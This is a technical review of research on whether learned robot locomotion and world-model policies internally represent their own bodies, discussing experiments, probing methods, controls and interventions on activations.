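Kumar and colleagues compared this with several alternatives in simulation, changing the load, friction and motor strength at random about once a second.

| Policy | Information about body and ground | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | The code estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Robust | No code in training or testing | 62.4% |
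| System identification | Estimates of the 17 separate values | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | The code in training only | 52.1% |

Removing the adaptation module lowered success by 21 percentage points, so the walking policy depended on the code it supplied. But the Robust policy, which was trained without a code, did better than the walking policy did without its module. It succeeded in most episodes using only its current readings and its last action. Those inputs contain some information about the load, since a knee that sags below its commanded angle is probably carrying more weight. But the policy can respond to the sag without keeping an estimate of the weight.

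On the real robot, RMA carried loads of up to 12 kg, as much as the robot weighs, with a high success rate over five trials. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward once the load passed 8 kg. Kumar and colleagues limited the comparisons to avoid damaging the robot, so they didn't test the Robust policy on it. The load tests therefore show that the code matters to a policy trained with one, but not how well a policy trained without one would have done.

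In another test, the robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. Two of the eight numbers changed when it began to slip, and they stayed changed after its gait had roughly recovered. Each step on the oil gave fresh evidence that the ground was slippery, so the lasting change doesn't show that the robot stored an estimate. The test also changed the ground rather than the body, and the code mixes information about the two. Kumar and colleagues consider this mixing an advantage, because different combinations of values can have identical effects on the robot's movement and the policy only has to produce the right action. It is a drawback for someone who wants to read the robot's load from its activations.

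Some later systems estimate properties of the body separately. *LOAD*, the system in *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), uses two recurrent networks. One condenses the robot's recent movements into a feature with no assigned meaning, and the other estimates how an unknown load has changed the mass properties of the torso. The walking policy receives both outputs. A researcher could check the second network's estimate against the real load.

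In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the experimenters changed the robot's body in the middle of a walk, either by cutting the range of the joints in the front right leg to 30 per cent or by adding 5 kg to the trunk. Under the policy without adaptation, the robot usually lost its balance and fell soon afterwards. Under the adapting policy, it responded to the load by lowering its trunk and keeping each foot on the ground for longer. In simulation, an end-to-end baseline that adapts only implicitly did worse than both versions of the adapting policy. Kumar and colleagues similarly reported that a single policy that took the history of readings and actions directly, without a separate adaptation module, walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

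In all these systems, the designers built in a code or an estimate and trained a network to produce it. The systems' success shows that recent movement contains usable information about the body, but it gives little evidence about whether a policy would form such an estimate without being explicitly trained to.

### Learning from a fall

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) built no such estimate into *LocoFormer*. They trained one policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and gave it no description of their dimensions or masses. The policy receives joint readings in a fixed list that covers the joints of most current legged robots, and these readings may reveal which joints a robot has. It has to infer everything else about the body. Its transformer network can use up to 896 past time steps, or about 18 seconds, and keeps this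 memory when the robot falls and starts again.

LocoFormer scored 0.96 on average on ten simulated robots that were not in its training set. A score of 1 means reaching a randomly chosen goal. Five seconds of practice beforehand raised the average to 0.98, and policies trained separately for each robot scored 0.99. A version with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a smaller kind of recurrent memory, scored 0.37 after the same training, so memory alone is not enough for a high score.

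Another policy received the robot's exact kinematics but had a memory of only 64 steps, a little over a second. It averaged 0.78, and on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, it scored 0.07 against LocoFormer's 0.87. The kinematics didn't make up for the short memory, perhaps because they leave out mass and motor strength. Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy with both the kinematics and the long memory, so it isn't clear how much of LocoFormer's advantage comes from inferring the body's geometry.

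They then altered real robots' bodies mid-walk. When they locked one knee of a Go2, a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. The training set contained no three-legged robots. On stilts, the Go2 took a few unsteady steps before it settled. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then moved forward with large swings of its thighs. A wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released.

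These recoveries are impressive, but they are demonstrations reported without trial counts or a comparison policy on the same damaged robots. If the policy had kept an outdated representation of its wheels, it would have continued walking for a while after they were released. The wheel test could have shown this, but Liu and colleagues don't report how long the switch back took.

Their test across several attempts is more informative. A robot balancing on two legs, without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt and was walking stably by its third. Each attempt started afresh, so the robot was not just regaining its balance after a disturbance. One demonstration could be luck, but the team also ran simulations with robots whose properties ranged twice as widely as in training. All four body types stayed up longer in a six-second test when they had more practice beforehand.

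The policy therefore uses its history, but not necessarily to estimate its body. Its memory holds activations from earlier steps, including the steps that led to a fall. It could use these activations to avoid actions that went badly and repeat ones that went well, without estimating the length of its legs.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the activations of the network's second layer over 4,096 runs with four different humanoids. In the first second, the four bodies produced similar activations, but by five seconds the activations had separated into a cluster for each body. They interpret the clusters as internal models specific to each body. The timing fits a policy that gathers evidence about its body as it walks, but a network that merely kept a record of recent movements would also produce separate clusters, because different bodies move differently. They didn't alter the activations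 to see whether the robot would then walk as though it had another body.

### A thousand bodies, each with a description

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tests whether training a policy on more bodies helps it control new ones. The team generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods, which have six legs. The robots differ in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and their joints' range of motion. Mass distribution, joint damping and motor type stay fixed within each class.

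The team first trained a separate expert policy for each robot, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. A single student policy then learned to imitate the experts on 817 of the robots and was tested on the rest. The student receives a description of each body that lists fixed properties of every joint and its motor, so it doesn't need to infer these properties from its movements. The network uses each joint's list to weight the joint's current readings and to produce the joint's action.

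Training on more bodies improved performance on unseen robots. Within a class, going from 5 per cent of the training robots to all of them could double the reward. Quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving after about 100 bodies, but humanoids improved throughout. When the team collected more data on each of only 5 per cent of the bodies, performance soon levelled off, so the variety of bodies mattered, not only the amount of data. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (Shojaei, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, disputes the general assumption that diverse training data improves transfer between robots. The two findings may be compatible, because the scaling experiment tested one form of transfer, in which the policy receives a description of the new body and no further training.

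The student also controlled two real robots that it had not trained on, the Go2 and the H1 humanoid, though the training set included robots with similar skeletons. It did worse on the H1. The team then restricted the Go2's right rear knee. According to the text, the knee kept 20 per cent of its normal range, but a figure caption describes a restriction "by 20%", which would be much milder. The robot held that leg further back and walked with a stable limp. If the description given to the policy included the new limit, the limp shows that the policy can use that information. If the description still gave the old limit, the policy must have adjusted through its current sensor readings.

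To examine what the student had learned, the team plotted the activations from which it computes its actions, using t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a flat map. Humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods formed separate clusters. Within each class, the robots grouped mainly by their number of knees, with smaller groups reflecting differences in geometry and joint range. The team concluded that the policy has a "meaningful and structured representation" of bodies.

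The clusters show that differences between bodies are still present just before the policy outputs its actions. But the policy received those differences as input, so finding them again is a bit like finding joint angles in a policy that receives joint sensor readings. Robots with different numbers of knees also need different actions, and activations that produce different actions will tend to separate on such a map. A more direct test would keep the robot the same and change the description given to the policy. If the description overstates a shin's length by 5 cm, and the policy uses that length to place the foot, the foot should land in the wrong place by a predictable amount.

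*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) combines a supplied description of the robot's body with memory. It takes the description from the robot's URDF file, a standard format that lists its links, joints and masses. It represents each joint and its attached link as one token, which includes the link's mass, inertia and centre of mass, and the tokens exchange information according to the robot's skeleton. For memory, a recurrent network summarises the robot's recent movements. The URDF file also sets the stiffness of the motors, so information about the body affects the robot's movement through the low-level controller as well as through the policy.

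Oh and colleagues tested one policy on two real quadrupeds over a 50-metre outdoor course, running them on four, three or two legs. For the three-legged tests, they locked one leg and left it attached, so the robot still carried the leg's weight, unlike the training robots that were missing a leg.

| Configuration | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs, familiar arrangement | 20 of 20 |
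| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, unfamiliar arrangement | 7 of 10 |

In all three failures in the unfamiliar arrangement, the robot didn't lift its foot high enough and caught it on a branch or a raised edge. A policy with a wrong estimate of the load might make this mistake, but so might one that had never been trained on the gait.

In a simulated test on one set of four unseen robots, PolyMorph kept all four walking, while URMA, the architecture that the scaling study extended, failed on two. URMA also receives a description of the body, so access to that information can't explain the difference. Oh and colleagues credit PolyMorph's training and the way it follows the robot's skeleton, and suggest that URMA's lack of recurrent memory hurts it. They didn't test PolyMorph without its memory, so we can't tell how much it learned about each body from the description and how much from walking.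 Its activations also cluster by number of legs, with unseen robots near similar familiar ones, but the same doubts apply as in the scaling study. Oh and colleagues say that PolyMorph performs worse on bodies whose structure differs greatly from those in training.

### Does a code for the task have to carry the body?

Shojaei (2026), in *Task Representations Sufficient for Control Cannot Hide the Robot Body*, argues that it is often impossible to describe a task in a way that is the same for every robot. Many researchers want such a description so that a plan made for one arm also works for another. The preprint, also not peer-reviewed, claims that any continuous code sufficient for control must reveal which body it came from, provided that different bodies behave differently. If that were right, a policy could hardly avoid encoding its body.

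The proof is simple. Suppose a code makes it possible to predict how fast a robot actually moved, and suppose the robot's movement gives away which robot it was. One can then predict the movement from the code and identify the robot from the prediction, so the code gives away the robot too. If a classifier identifies the body from its true velocity with accuracy $a$, some probe can identify it from the code with an accuracy of at least

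$$a - \inf_t\left[\delta(t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{t^2}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error in predicting the velocity, and $\delta(t)$ is the share of cases within distance $t$ of the point where the classifier would change its answer. The bracketed term is the accuracy lost through imperfect prediction, for the most favourable choice of $t$.

The proof depends on an unusual definition of "sufficient for control", under which a code must predict the velocity the robot achieved, including its wobbles. A policy has to choose an action, and may be able to do that without predicting how much the body will wobble.

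Shojaei tested the claim on three simulated walkers with four, six and eight legs. A flexible classifier given only the body's velocity identified the walker correctly 90 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing and 37 per cent for a linear probe. One clue was that the four-legged walker's forward speed varied about two and a half times as much as the eight-legged one's. However, each walker had a separately trained gait policy, so the classifier may have recognised the policy's gait rather than the body. Training two policies for the same walker would show whether the classifier could tell those apart too. The same experiment with three robot arms gave similar results, with 86 per cent for the classifier and 34 per cent for the linear probe.

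The trained codes add little support. A flexible probe identified the walker at least 98 per cent of the time from each of the nine codes, including one that predicted velocity badly. It also identified the walker every time from the codes of random, untrained networks. Shojaei acknowledges that the codes reveal the walker mostly because each body has a separate encoder, and bases the argument on the velocity measurements.

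The preprint's results also show that little of the code carries the body's identity. When Shojaei rounded the code to one of 64 symbols, it kept 98.9 per cent of the information about velocity, by the preprint's measure, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 89 to 47 per cent. With eight symbols, the code kept 89 per cent of that information and accuracy fell to 40 per cent. So most of the information that identifies the body lies in fine details of movement that a controller may not need. A code can also distinguish three walkers without containing the length or mass of any leg.

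A companion preprint, *A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), tries to describe the task without reference to the body. Six simulated arms had to touch up to four targets in order. After transfer to a new arm, a policy whose plan kept track of the next target succeeded in 59 per cent of the tasks with two to four targets, compared with 1.8 per cent for a policy that had to work out the next target itself. Policies that received the next target directly from the simulator did as well as those with a plan, so the improvement came from information about the task's progress, not about the body.

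In the best version, the plan also gave the distance and direction to the target as continuous coordinates. A version that rounded these to 78 discrete symbols succeeded in 48 per cent of the same tasks. The coordinates specify where the hand should go but don't predict how the arm will get there, so a continuous code can be useful for control without being "sufficient" in the sense of the proof.

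The plan never encodes the arm, so another part of the system has to account for it. In the transfer experiment, each new arm got its own input and output layers, trained on demonstrations with that arm. For 13 further arms without this training, the system used inverse kinematics, which relies on a supplied model of the arm's geometry. It reached single targets in 45 per cent of attempts and four in a row in 30 per cent. When a learned controller meant to work on any arm replaced inverse kinematics, these rates fell to 8 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

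## Reading body information from a policy's activations

When a policy's activations cluster by robot, the clusters don't show which property of the body separates them. An experimenter can test for a specific property by training a probe to predict it from the trained policy's activations.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The experimenter first records activations. For π0.5, the VLA studied in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), this means feeding in the observations from recorded episodes and saving the output of every layer. The experimenter then labels each saved set of activations with the true value of the chosen property at that moment. A simulator can supply this value for both torso tilt and forearm length.

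A linear probe predicts the label $y_i$ as a weighted sum of the activations, $\hat{y}_i = w^\top h_i + b$, where $h_i$ is the list of activations at moment $i$ and $w$ holds one weight for each of them. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such a probe, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a probe with hundreds of weights can fit accidents of the recording. If the activations and labels both average zero, $b$ drops out and the solution is

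$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y,$$

where $H$ has one row of activations per moment, $y$ is the column of labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy's own weights stay frozen throughout.

The experimenter then scores the probe on recordings that it was not fitted to:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average label in the test recordings. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. Suppose half the test robots have 25 cm forearms and half have 30 cm. Guessing the average, 27.5 cm, is always wrong by 2.5 cm. A probe that is always wrong by 1 cm scores $1 - 1/6.25 = 0.84$.

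Test and training recordings should come from different episodes. A policy that acts 50 times a second has almost the same activations from one step to the next, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) splits its data by episode and reports errors in degrees and centimetres, which are easier to compare between robots than $R^2$.

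It also fits small neural networks as probes. These can find information that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal, but they may also compute some of what the experimenter credits to the policy. Given joint angles and enough examples, a neural network could learn an arm's forward kinematics by itself.

### High scores that mean little

Joint angles found in a policy's activations may just be copied from its input, whatever form that input takes. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 receives its posture readings as text, OpenVLA-OFT receives them as continuous values in the language model's input sequence, and GR00T N1 sends them directly to the part of the network that produces actions.

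A layer can pass on its input without any training. Suppose 12 joint angles enter a layer of 256 units with random weights, and each unit outputs a weighted sum of the angles. That gives 256 equations for 12 unknowns, so a linear probe can almost always recover the angles exactly. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, which makes linear recovery less exact but usually preserves much of the information. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a flexible probe identified Shojaei's walkers every time from the codes of untrained networks.

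Forearm length is rarely an input, but a probe that predicts it accurately may only have learned to tell the robots apart. Suppose an experimenter records 4,000 moments from each of eight robots. The data set has 32,000 rows but only eight forearm lengths. If each robot's activations form a tight, separate cluster, a linear probe with 256 weights can usually match any eight numbers to the clusters, even incorrect forearm lengths. It will also score close to 1 on new episodes from the same robots.

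### Controls

An **input-only baseline** is a probe of the same kind trained on the policy's inputs instead of its activations. If the policy has a memory, the baseline needs the same history of inputs, because past inputs also contain information about the body. A probe trained on an **untrained network** with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of this information the architecture preserves without training. If the probe on the trained policy's activations scores better than both, training has made the property easier to read.

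*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), an early study of a walking robot, shows how much such comparisons matter. The researchers trained some policies on a biped whose physical properties varied and others on one whose properties stayed fixed. A decoder network then estimated those properties from each policy's recurrent hidden state. For most properties, it did about as well with the policies trained without variation. The researchers suggest that recurrent networks compress their recent inputs anyway, and that this record is enough for a rough estimate. The exception was the pelvis's centre of mass, for which the decoder's average error was 1.8 mm for the policies trained with variation and 3.0 mm for the others. This is some of the better evidence that a policy can learn to store a body parameter without being trained to predict it, though it concerns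 one parameter out of several.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports a related result for objects. As the hand handled a cube, a probe's accuracy at predicting some of the physical parameters from the policy's hidden state rose to over 80 per cent, although the policy hadn't been trained to store them. A network that only stored its recent inputs would produce a similar rise. A block-turning policy stored more about the object's mass than the Rubik's cube policy did. The paper attributes this to mass mattering more in the block task, where too much force is a bigger risk.

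**Control tasks** measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang devised them to test whether a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs reads grammar from a language model's activations or learns the answer for each word. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label, fixed wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have memorised most of the answers.

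For robots, the equivalent is to assign each body a random forearm length and keep it fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design for positions in a language model's chain of reasoning, and adds a second control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Shuffling within a body would suit a property that changes while the body stays the same, such as the load on a robot's back. For continuous quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces selectivity with the proportional reduction in error from the control task to the real task. If a forearm probe has an error of 1 cm on the real lengths and 2.5 cm on shuffled ones, the reduction is 0.6.

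Control tasks don't detect copying. A probe can easily read copied joint angles but can't easily learn random labels, so it will be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. They do encode copied joint angles, but finding them there isn't a discovery. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. For example, if activations clearly distinguish every robot, a probe can easily learn random labels for them, whether or not the activations also encode forearm length.

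The most useful control for a body parameter is to test the probe on **held-out bodies**. An experimenter could fit the probe on robots with forearms of 20 to 24 cm and 26 to 30 cm, then test it on robots with 25 cm forearms. Memorising the training lengths would not help the probe on these new robots. The robots' body properties also have to vary independently. Among real robots, long legs tend to come with heavy trunks and strong motors, so a probe could predict a new robot's leg length from information about its mass.

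If a probe passes all these tests, the activations carry information about the property in an easily extracted form, and training helped put it there. That meets the information criterion for a representation, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the information. The title of *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of vision-language robot policies, describes this gap.

### SleepWalking

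*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probed two walking policies, one for a humanoid and one for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Both policies climb stairs without cameras, so they can detect the steps only by touching them. Each passes its sensor readings through a recurrent network, a shared layer and two further layers, the last of which has 128 units and feeds directly into the action. The team fitted separate ridge probes to the shared layer and the two after it, then tested them in simulated environments not used for fitting.

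These are the humanoid's scores at the last hidden layer:

| Quantity | Supplied as input | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | Yes | 0.97 |
| Torso's linear velocity | No | 0.76 |
| Direction of gravity relative to the torso | Yes | 0.69 |
| Slope of the ground ahead | No | 0.66 |
| Heights of 54 points on the ground | No | 0.54 |
| Joint velocities | Yes | 0.50 |
| Torso's angular velocity | Yes | 0.46 |

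The lower scores are more surprising. The policy receives the torso's angular velocity at every step, but a linear probe on the last hidden layer recovers less than half of its variance. The network therefore doesn't simply pass its input along, and some of that input becomes harder for the probe to recover than the slope of the ground, which the network has to infer.

The 0.97 for the previous action is less impressive than it looks, because the probe may largely be reading the action the policy is about to take. That action is a simple function of the last hidden layer, and the training reward penalises abrupt changes between consecutive actions. The full set of 50 inputs also scored 0.97 as a group, but Pan and colleagues weight group scores by variance. Several inputs scored far lower individually, so the group score must come mostly from a few that vary a lot.

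Linear velocity and terrain aren't inputs, so the policy seems to have inferred them from its movements. However, it was trained to make them readable, because a second network, used only in training, had to reconstruct the next step's velocity, sensor readings and ground heights from the shared layer. Pan and colleagues accept that this explains high scores in the shared layer, and rely more on the information still being readable after two further layers, which the reconstruction doesn't train directly. Those layers might preserve a lot of it even with random weights, and the study reports no baseline from an untrained network or from the inputs alone. The inputs should predict some of the robot's actual velocity if it roughly obeys its commands, because they include the commanded velocity.

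Such training targets can have a large effect. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) examines world models, networks that predict what will happen next. In two world models trained without a target for the robot's posture, the correlation between the hand's true rotation and a probe's estimate was at most 0.11. With such a target, it was 0.98. Probing a policy trained with reconstruction targets therefore isn't a good test of whether policies develop body representations unprompted.

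Pan and colleagues also probed for the reconstruction network's estimates, which can differ from the truth. When the humanoid's foot first hit a stair, the estimated slope was 0.175 radians and the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose to more than 0.5 within half a second, then moved back towards the true value as the robot got its footing. At the last hidden layer, the estimated ground heights scored 0.92 and the true ones 0.54. This is partly because the estimates come from the shared layer, but it also suggests that the activations follow the network's estimates of the terrain, which are sometimes wrong.

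At the last hidden layer, probes recovered the direction of gravity, which gives the torso's tilt, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid. For estimated ground heights, the scores were 0.72 on the Go1 and 0.92 on the humanoid. Pan and colleagues say this is consistent with the Go1's policy organising its evidence about terrain around the tilt of its body, and the humanoid's policy representing the ground more explicitly. That may be right, but $R^2$ also depends on how much the quantity varies. If a probe's typical error is 2°, its score is 0.84 when the torso's tilt typically varies by 5°, but 0.69 when it varies by 3.6°. If the humanoid holds its torso steadier than the Go1, that alone could explain the difference in their tilt scores. Comparing the probes' errors in degrees would help to show whether it does.

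The reported targets describe posture, movement, past actions and terrain, but none is a body parameter. Body parameters did vary during training, when the mass of each link changed by up to 20 per cent and motor stiffness ranged from half to double its usual value. A probe for either would have tested more directly whether the policy learns about its body.

A high probe score this close to the output doesn't show that the policy uses the information. The humanoid has 13 motorised joints, so its action is a list of 13 numbers, which the output layer computes as weighted sums of 128 activations. Those activations can therefore change in at least 115 independent directions without changing the action. A probe could read the torso's tilt from one of these directions, where it has no effect on the robot's behaviour.

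### A world model of eight quadrupeds

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compares activations across robots with different body structures. Its Quadrupedal World Model (QWM) learns to predict the movements of eight commercial four-legged robots, and a policy trains on these predictions. The model receives a ten-number description of each robot, $\mu$, which covers features such as leg lengths, mass and motor strength.

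QWM keeps two internal states. The recurrent state $h_t$ is its memory, and the stochastic state $z_t$ is a random sample whose probabilities depend on the memory and the latest sensor readings. The memory follows the rule

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \mu),$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action. The team recorded 4,096 pairs of states from each robot and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. The recurrent states formed a separate cluster for each robot, with similar robots close together. The stochastic states formed a single mixed cloud. The team concludes that the recurrent state carries the robot's identity as well as its current motion, while the stochastic state carries almost nothing but the motion.

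The clusters in the recurrent state come partly from its input. The description $\mu$ enters the state at every step, so an untrained network would probably form clusters too, and robots with similar descriptions would probably end up near each other. The clusters also don't show that the state can hold information about the body over time, because the model receives that information again at each step. When the team stopped feeding $\mu$ into the recurrent state, learning was slower and the final reward was lower. They take this as evidence that the state can't retain the body's properties unless it receives $\mu$ at every step.

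Another version received no description of the robot. It learned to stay upright for whole episodes, though with a lower reward than the full model. Any information about the body in its recurrent state would have to come from the robot's movements, so this version would be more interesting to probe. The team analysed only the full model's states.

The measurements don't fully support the claim about the stochastic state. The silhouette score compares each point's distance from other points of the same robot with its distance from the nearest other robot's points. It is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for complete overlap, and the stochastic state scored 0.033. The team says the recurrent state scored substantially higher but doesn't give the number. Differences between robots also made up just 9.8 per cent of the stochastic state's total variance. But a state can contain information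 that takes up very little of its variance. If one of the stochastic state's 1,024 numbers identified the robot perfectly, and the rest varied just as much but were unrelated to the body, differences between robots would make up about 0.1 per cent of the variance, and a probe could still identify the robot every time. Training a classifier to identify the robot from the stochastic state would test the claim properly.

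The team also changed the robot's description while keeping the robot the same, a version of the test that the scaling study of a thousand robots lacked. They randomly scaled nearly every feature in $\mu$ up or down by up to 20 per cent. On three robots that the model had not trained on, QWM's policy then stayed up for between 71 and 82 per cent of its normal time. A policy that received the same description directly, without a world model, stayed up for between 33 and 42 per cent. Both policies therefore depend on the description, but staying up for less time is a general sign of trouble, not the specific error that a wrong leg length should cause.

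### Channels that follow the arm

Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, looked for body information in a network that predicts video of a simulated two-joint arm and a falling ball. The network has 32 channels, each a complete map of the scene, and activity in a channel can spread only between neighbouring points. The network receives the first three frames and then has to predict the rest from the motor commands alone.

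There are four commands, two for each joint. One sets the direction in which the joint moves, and the other sets its stiffness. Each command multiplies the activity of one channel. Nothing in training labels any part of the image as the arm. Afterwards, Nunley measured how strongly each of the four channels favoured the arm over the ball:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{channel activity over arm}\,/\,\text{channel activity over ball}}{\text{reconstruction activity over arm}\,/\,\text{reconstruction activity over ball}}.$$

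This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. The lower ratio corrects for how strongly the arm and the ball appear in the predicted image, so a value above 1 means the channel favours the arm more than the image alone would explain. The median was 2.18 for the shoulder's direction channel and 1.50 for the elbow's. Neither stiffness channel differed significantly from 1. Nunley's explanation is that a direction command moves the arm a long way, so predicting its effect requires information about where the arm is, while a change in stiffness has little immediate visible effect.

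One objection is that a channel multiplied by a motor command is bound to represent whatever that command moves. Nunley replies that neither this multiplication nor the local connections guarantee that the network will predict the video successfully, and claims only that if it does, it will have channels selective for the body. A stronger answer is that commands multiply the stiffness channels in exactly the same way, yet those channels didn't become selective, so the design alone can't explain the result. Training the network on videos paired with the wrong commands would be a further test, since this should remove the selectivity if it comes from the link between command and movement.

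The selective channels carry information about the arm's position, or posture. The arm's dimensions don't appear to have varied, so the experiment doesn't test for body parameters. The network is also a predictive model rather than a policy, and it can't predict video of a moving arm without information about the arm's position. Nunley also trained a catching policy inside the frozen model. When moved to the original physics simulation, this policy caught 81.5 per cent of the balls, compared with 89.0 per cent for policies trained there directly. But Nunley measured selectivity only in the model, so it isn't known whether the policy's activations are similarly selective.

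## Altering a policy's internal states

A probe can read a robot's tilt from activations that have no effect on how the robot moves. To find out whether a policy uses what the probe reads, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the robot moves differently.

The motor controller that keeps a running sum of its errors illustrates the main kinds of intervention. It holds a joint at position 0 against a load of 0.1, and its sum, $z$, has settled at 1. A lesion deletes an internal state. Holding $z$ at 0 leaves nothing to cancel the load, so the joint sags to 0.2. Freezing holds a state at its present value. Freezing $z$ at 1 makes no difference at first, but if the load then rises to 0.2, the joint sags to 0.2 and stays there. Steering pushes a state in a chosen direction. Adding 0.5 to $z$ moves the joint to −0.05 on the next step. Activation replacement copies in a state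 from another run. Under a load of 0.2, for example, $z$ reaches 2, and copying that value into the original run moves the joint to −0.1.

The lesion shows only that the controller needs $z$ for something. The replacement is more informative because, if $z$ stands for the load, we can predict the size and direction of the error. An interchange intervention, the strictest form of replacement, swaps the value of one variable between two runs, leaves everything else alone, and compares the resulting behaviour with an exact prediction.

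In a neural network, a variable such as forearm length is unlikely to have a unit to itself. Suppose an experimenter thinks it lies along a direction $w$, a list of weights scaled to length 1. The swap is then

$$h' = h + \left(w^\top h_{\text{donor}} - w^\top h\right)w,$$

where $h$ holds the activations in the run under study and $h_{\text{donor}}$ those from the other run. The result has the donor's value along $w$ and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to it.

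If the policy relies on this estimate, an arm with a 25 cm forearm should stop 5 cm short of its target when the donor's forearm is 30 cm long, and 2 cm short when it is 27 cm. A donor that also has a 25 cm forearm but is in a different posture should have no effect. An intervention that merely disrupted the controller would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The weights of a successful probe are an obvious first guess for the direction $w$, but several directions may carry the same information, and the policy may use one that the probe doesn't.

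### When a lesion makes the robot fall

A robot can fall after a lesion for reasons unrelated to what the deleted state represented. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its controller is a recurrent network with 3,609 hidden values, labelled after neurons in a fruit fly. The 135 values labelled as motor neurons set the target angles for 15 leg and waist joints of a simulated Unitree G1. The robot completed 61 of 63 combinations of terrain, speed and starting direction.

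In the 21 conditions where the robot started facing straight ahead, resetting the hidden state to zero before every step reduced successes from 19 to 0, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

This controller plainly depends on its hidden state. The state might hold an estimate of posture, the stage of the stride, or just a smoothed record of recent sensor readings. As Guan and colleagues point out, the reset also removes the interaction between the hidden values, in addition to what they carry from one step to the next. The update rule suggests a further problem:

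$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_tW + u_tB + b).$$

Here $u_t$ is the processed input, $W$, $B$ and $b$ are fixed numbers in the network, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The coefficient $\alpha$, which lies between 0.15 and 0.71, sets how far each hidden value moves towards its new level in one step. When $h_t$ is reset to zero at every step, a hidden value gets only 15 to 71 per cent of the way to that level before the next reset. The motor commands depend directly on the hidden values, so each reset weakens or distorts the commands. The robot would probably fall as a result, whatever its hidden state had stored.

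Copying in the hidden state from another moment of the walk would be a less disruptive test, because the values would stay within their normal range. If the copied state came from a robot carrying a load, the experimenter could also predict how the gait should change.

The team's other interventions had clearer results. At 252 recorded moments, they changed the input from the depth camera or cleared the network that processes it, and the action stayed exactly the same. Removing the input about the body and the movement command changed the action substantially. The depth network had output zero at all 37,785 steps of the normal runs. An engineer who saw only a diagram of the controller would probably assume that it used the camera. These results come from one trained controller in simulation, fed a constant artificial depth image, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

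### An emergent "self" in three robots

A robot's body stays the same as it learns one task after another. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, argue that the part of the network that changes least between tasks may therefore encode the body. They call this part the "self", but explicitly don't mean consciousness. Lipson also worked on the four-legged robot that discovered its own structure, but that robot was designed with a separate self-model. The 2026 paper examines whether something similar forms inside an ordinary policy.

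In the main experiment, a simulated quadruped with eight joints learned to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" (hop up and down), and repeated the sequence for 50 cycles. Each phase started from the previous phase's policy weights, and only the reward changed. The team made ten such runs and compared them with eight in which the robot only practised walking for the same number of phases. They also trained controls on wiggling or bobbing alone. A six-legged robot with 18 joints learned the same three behaviours in six runs. A robot arm learned four different sequences of three to five tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, with three runs of each.

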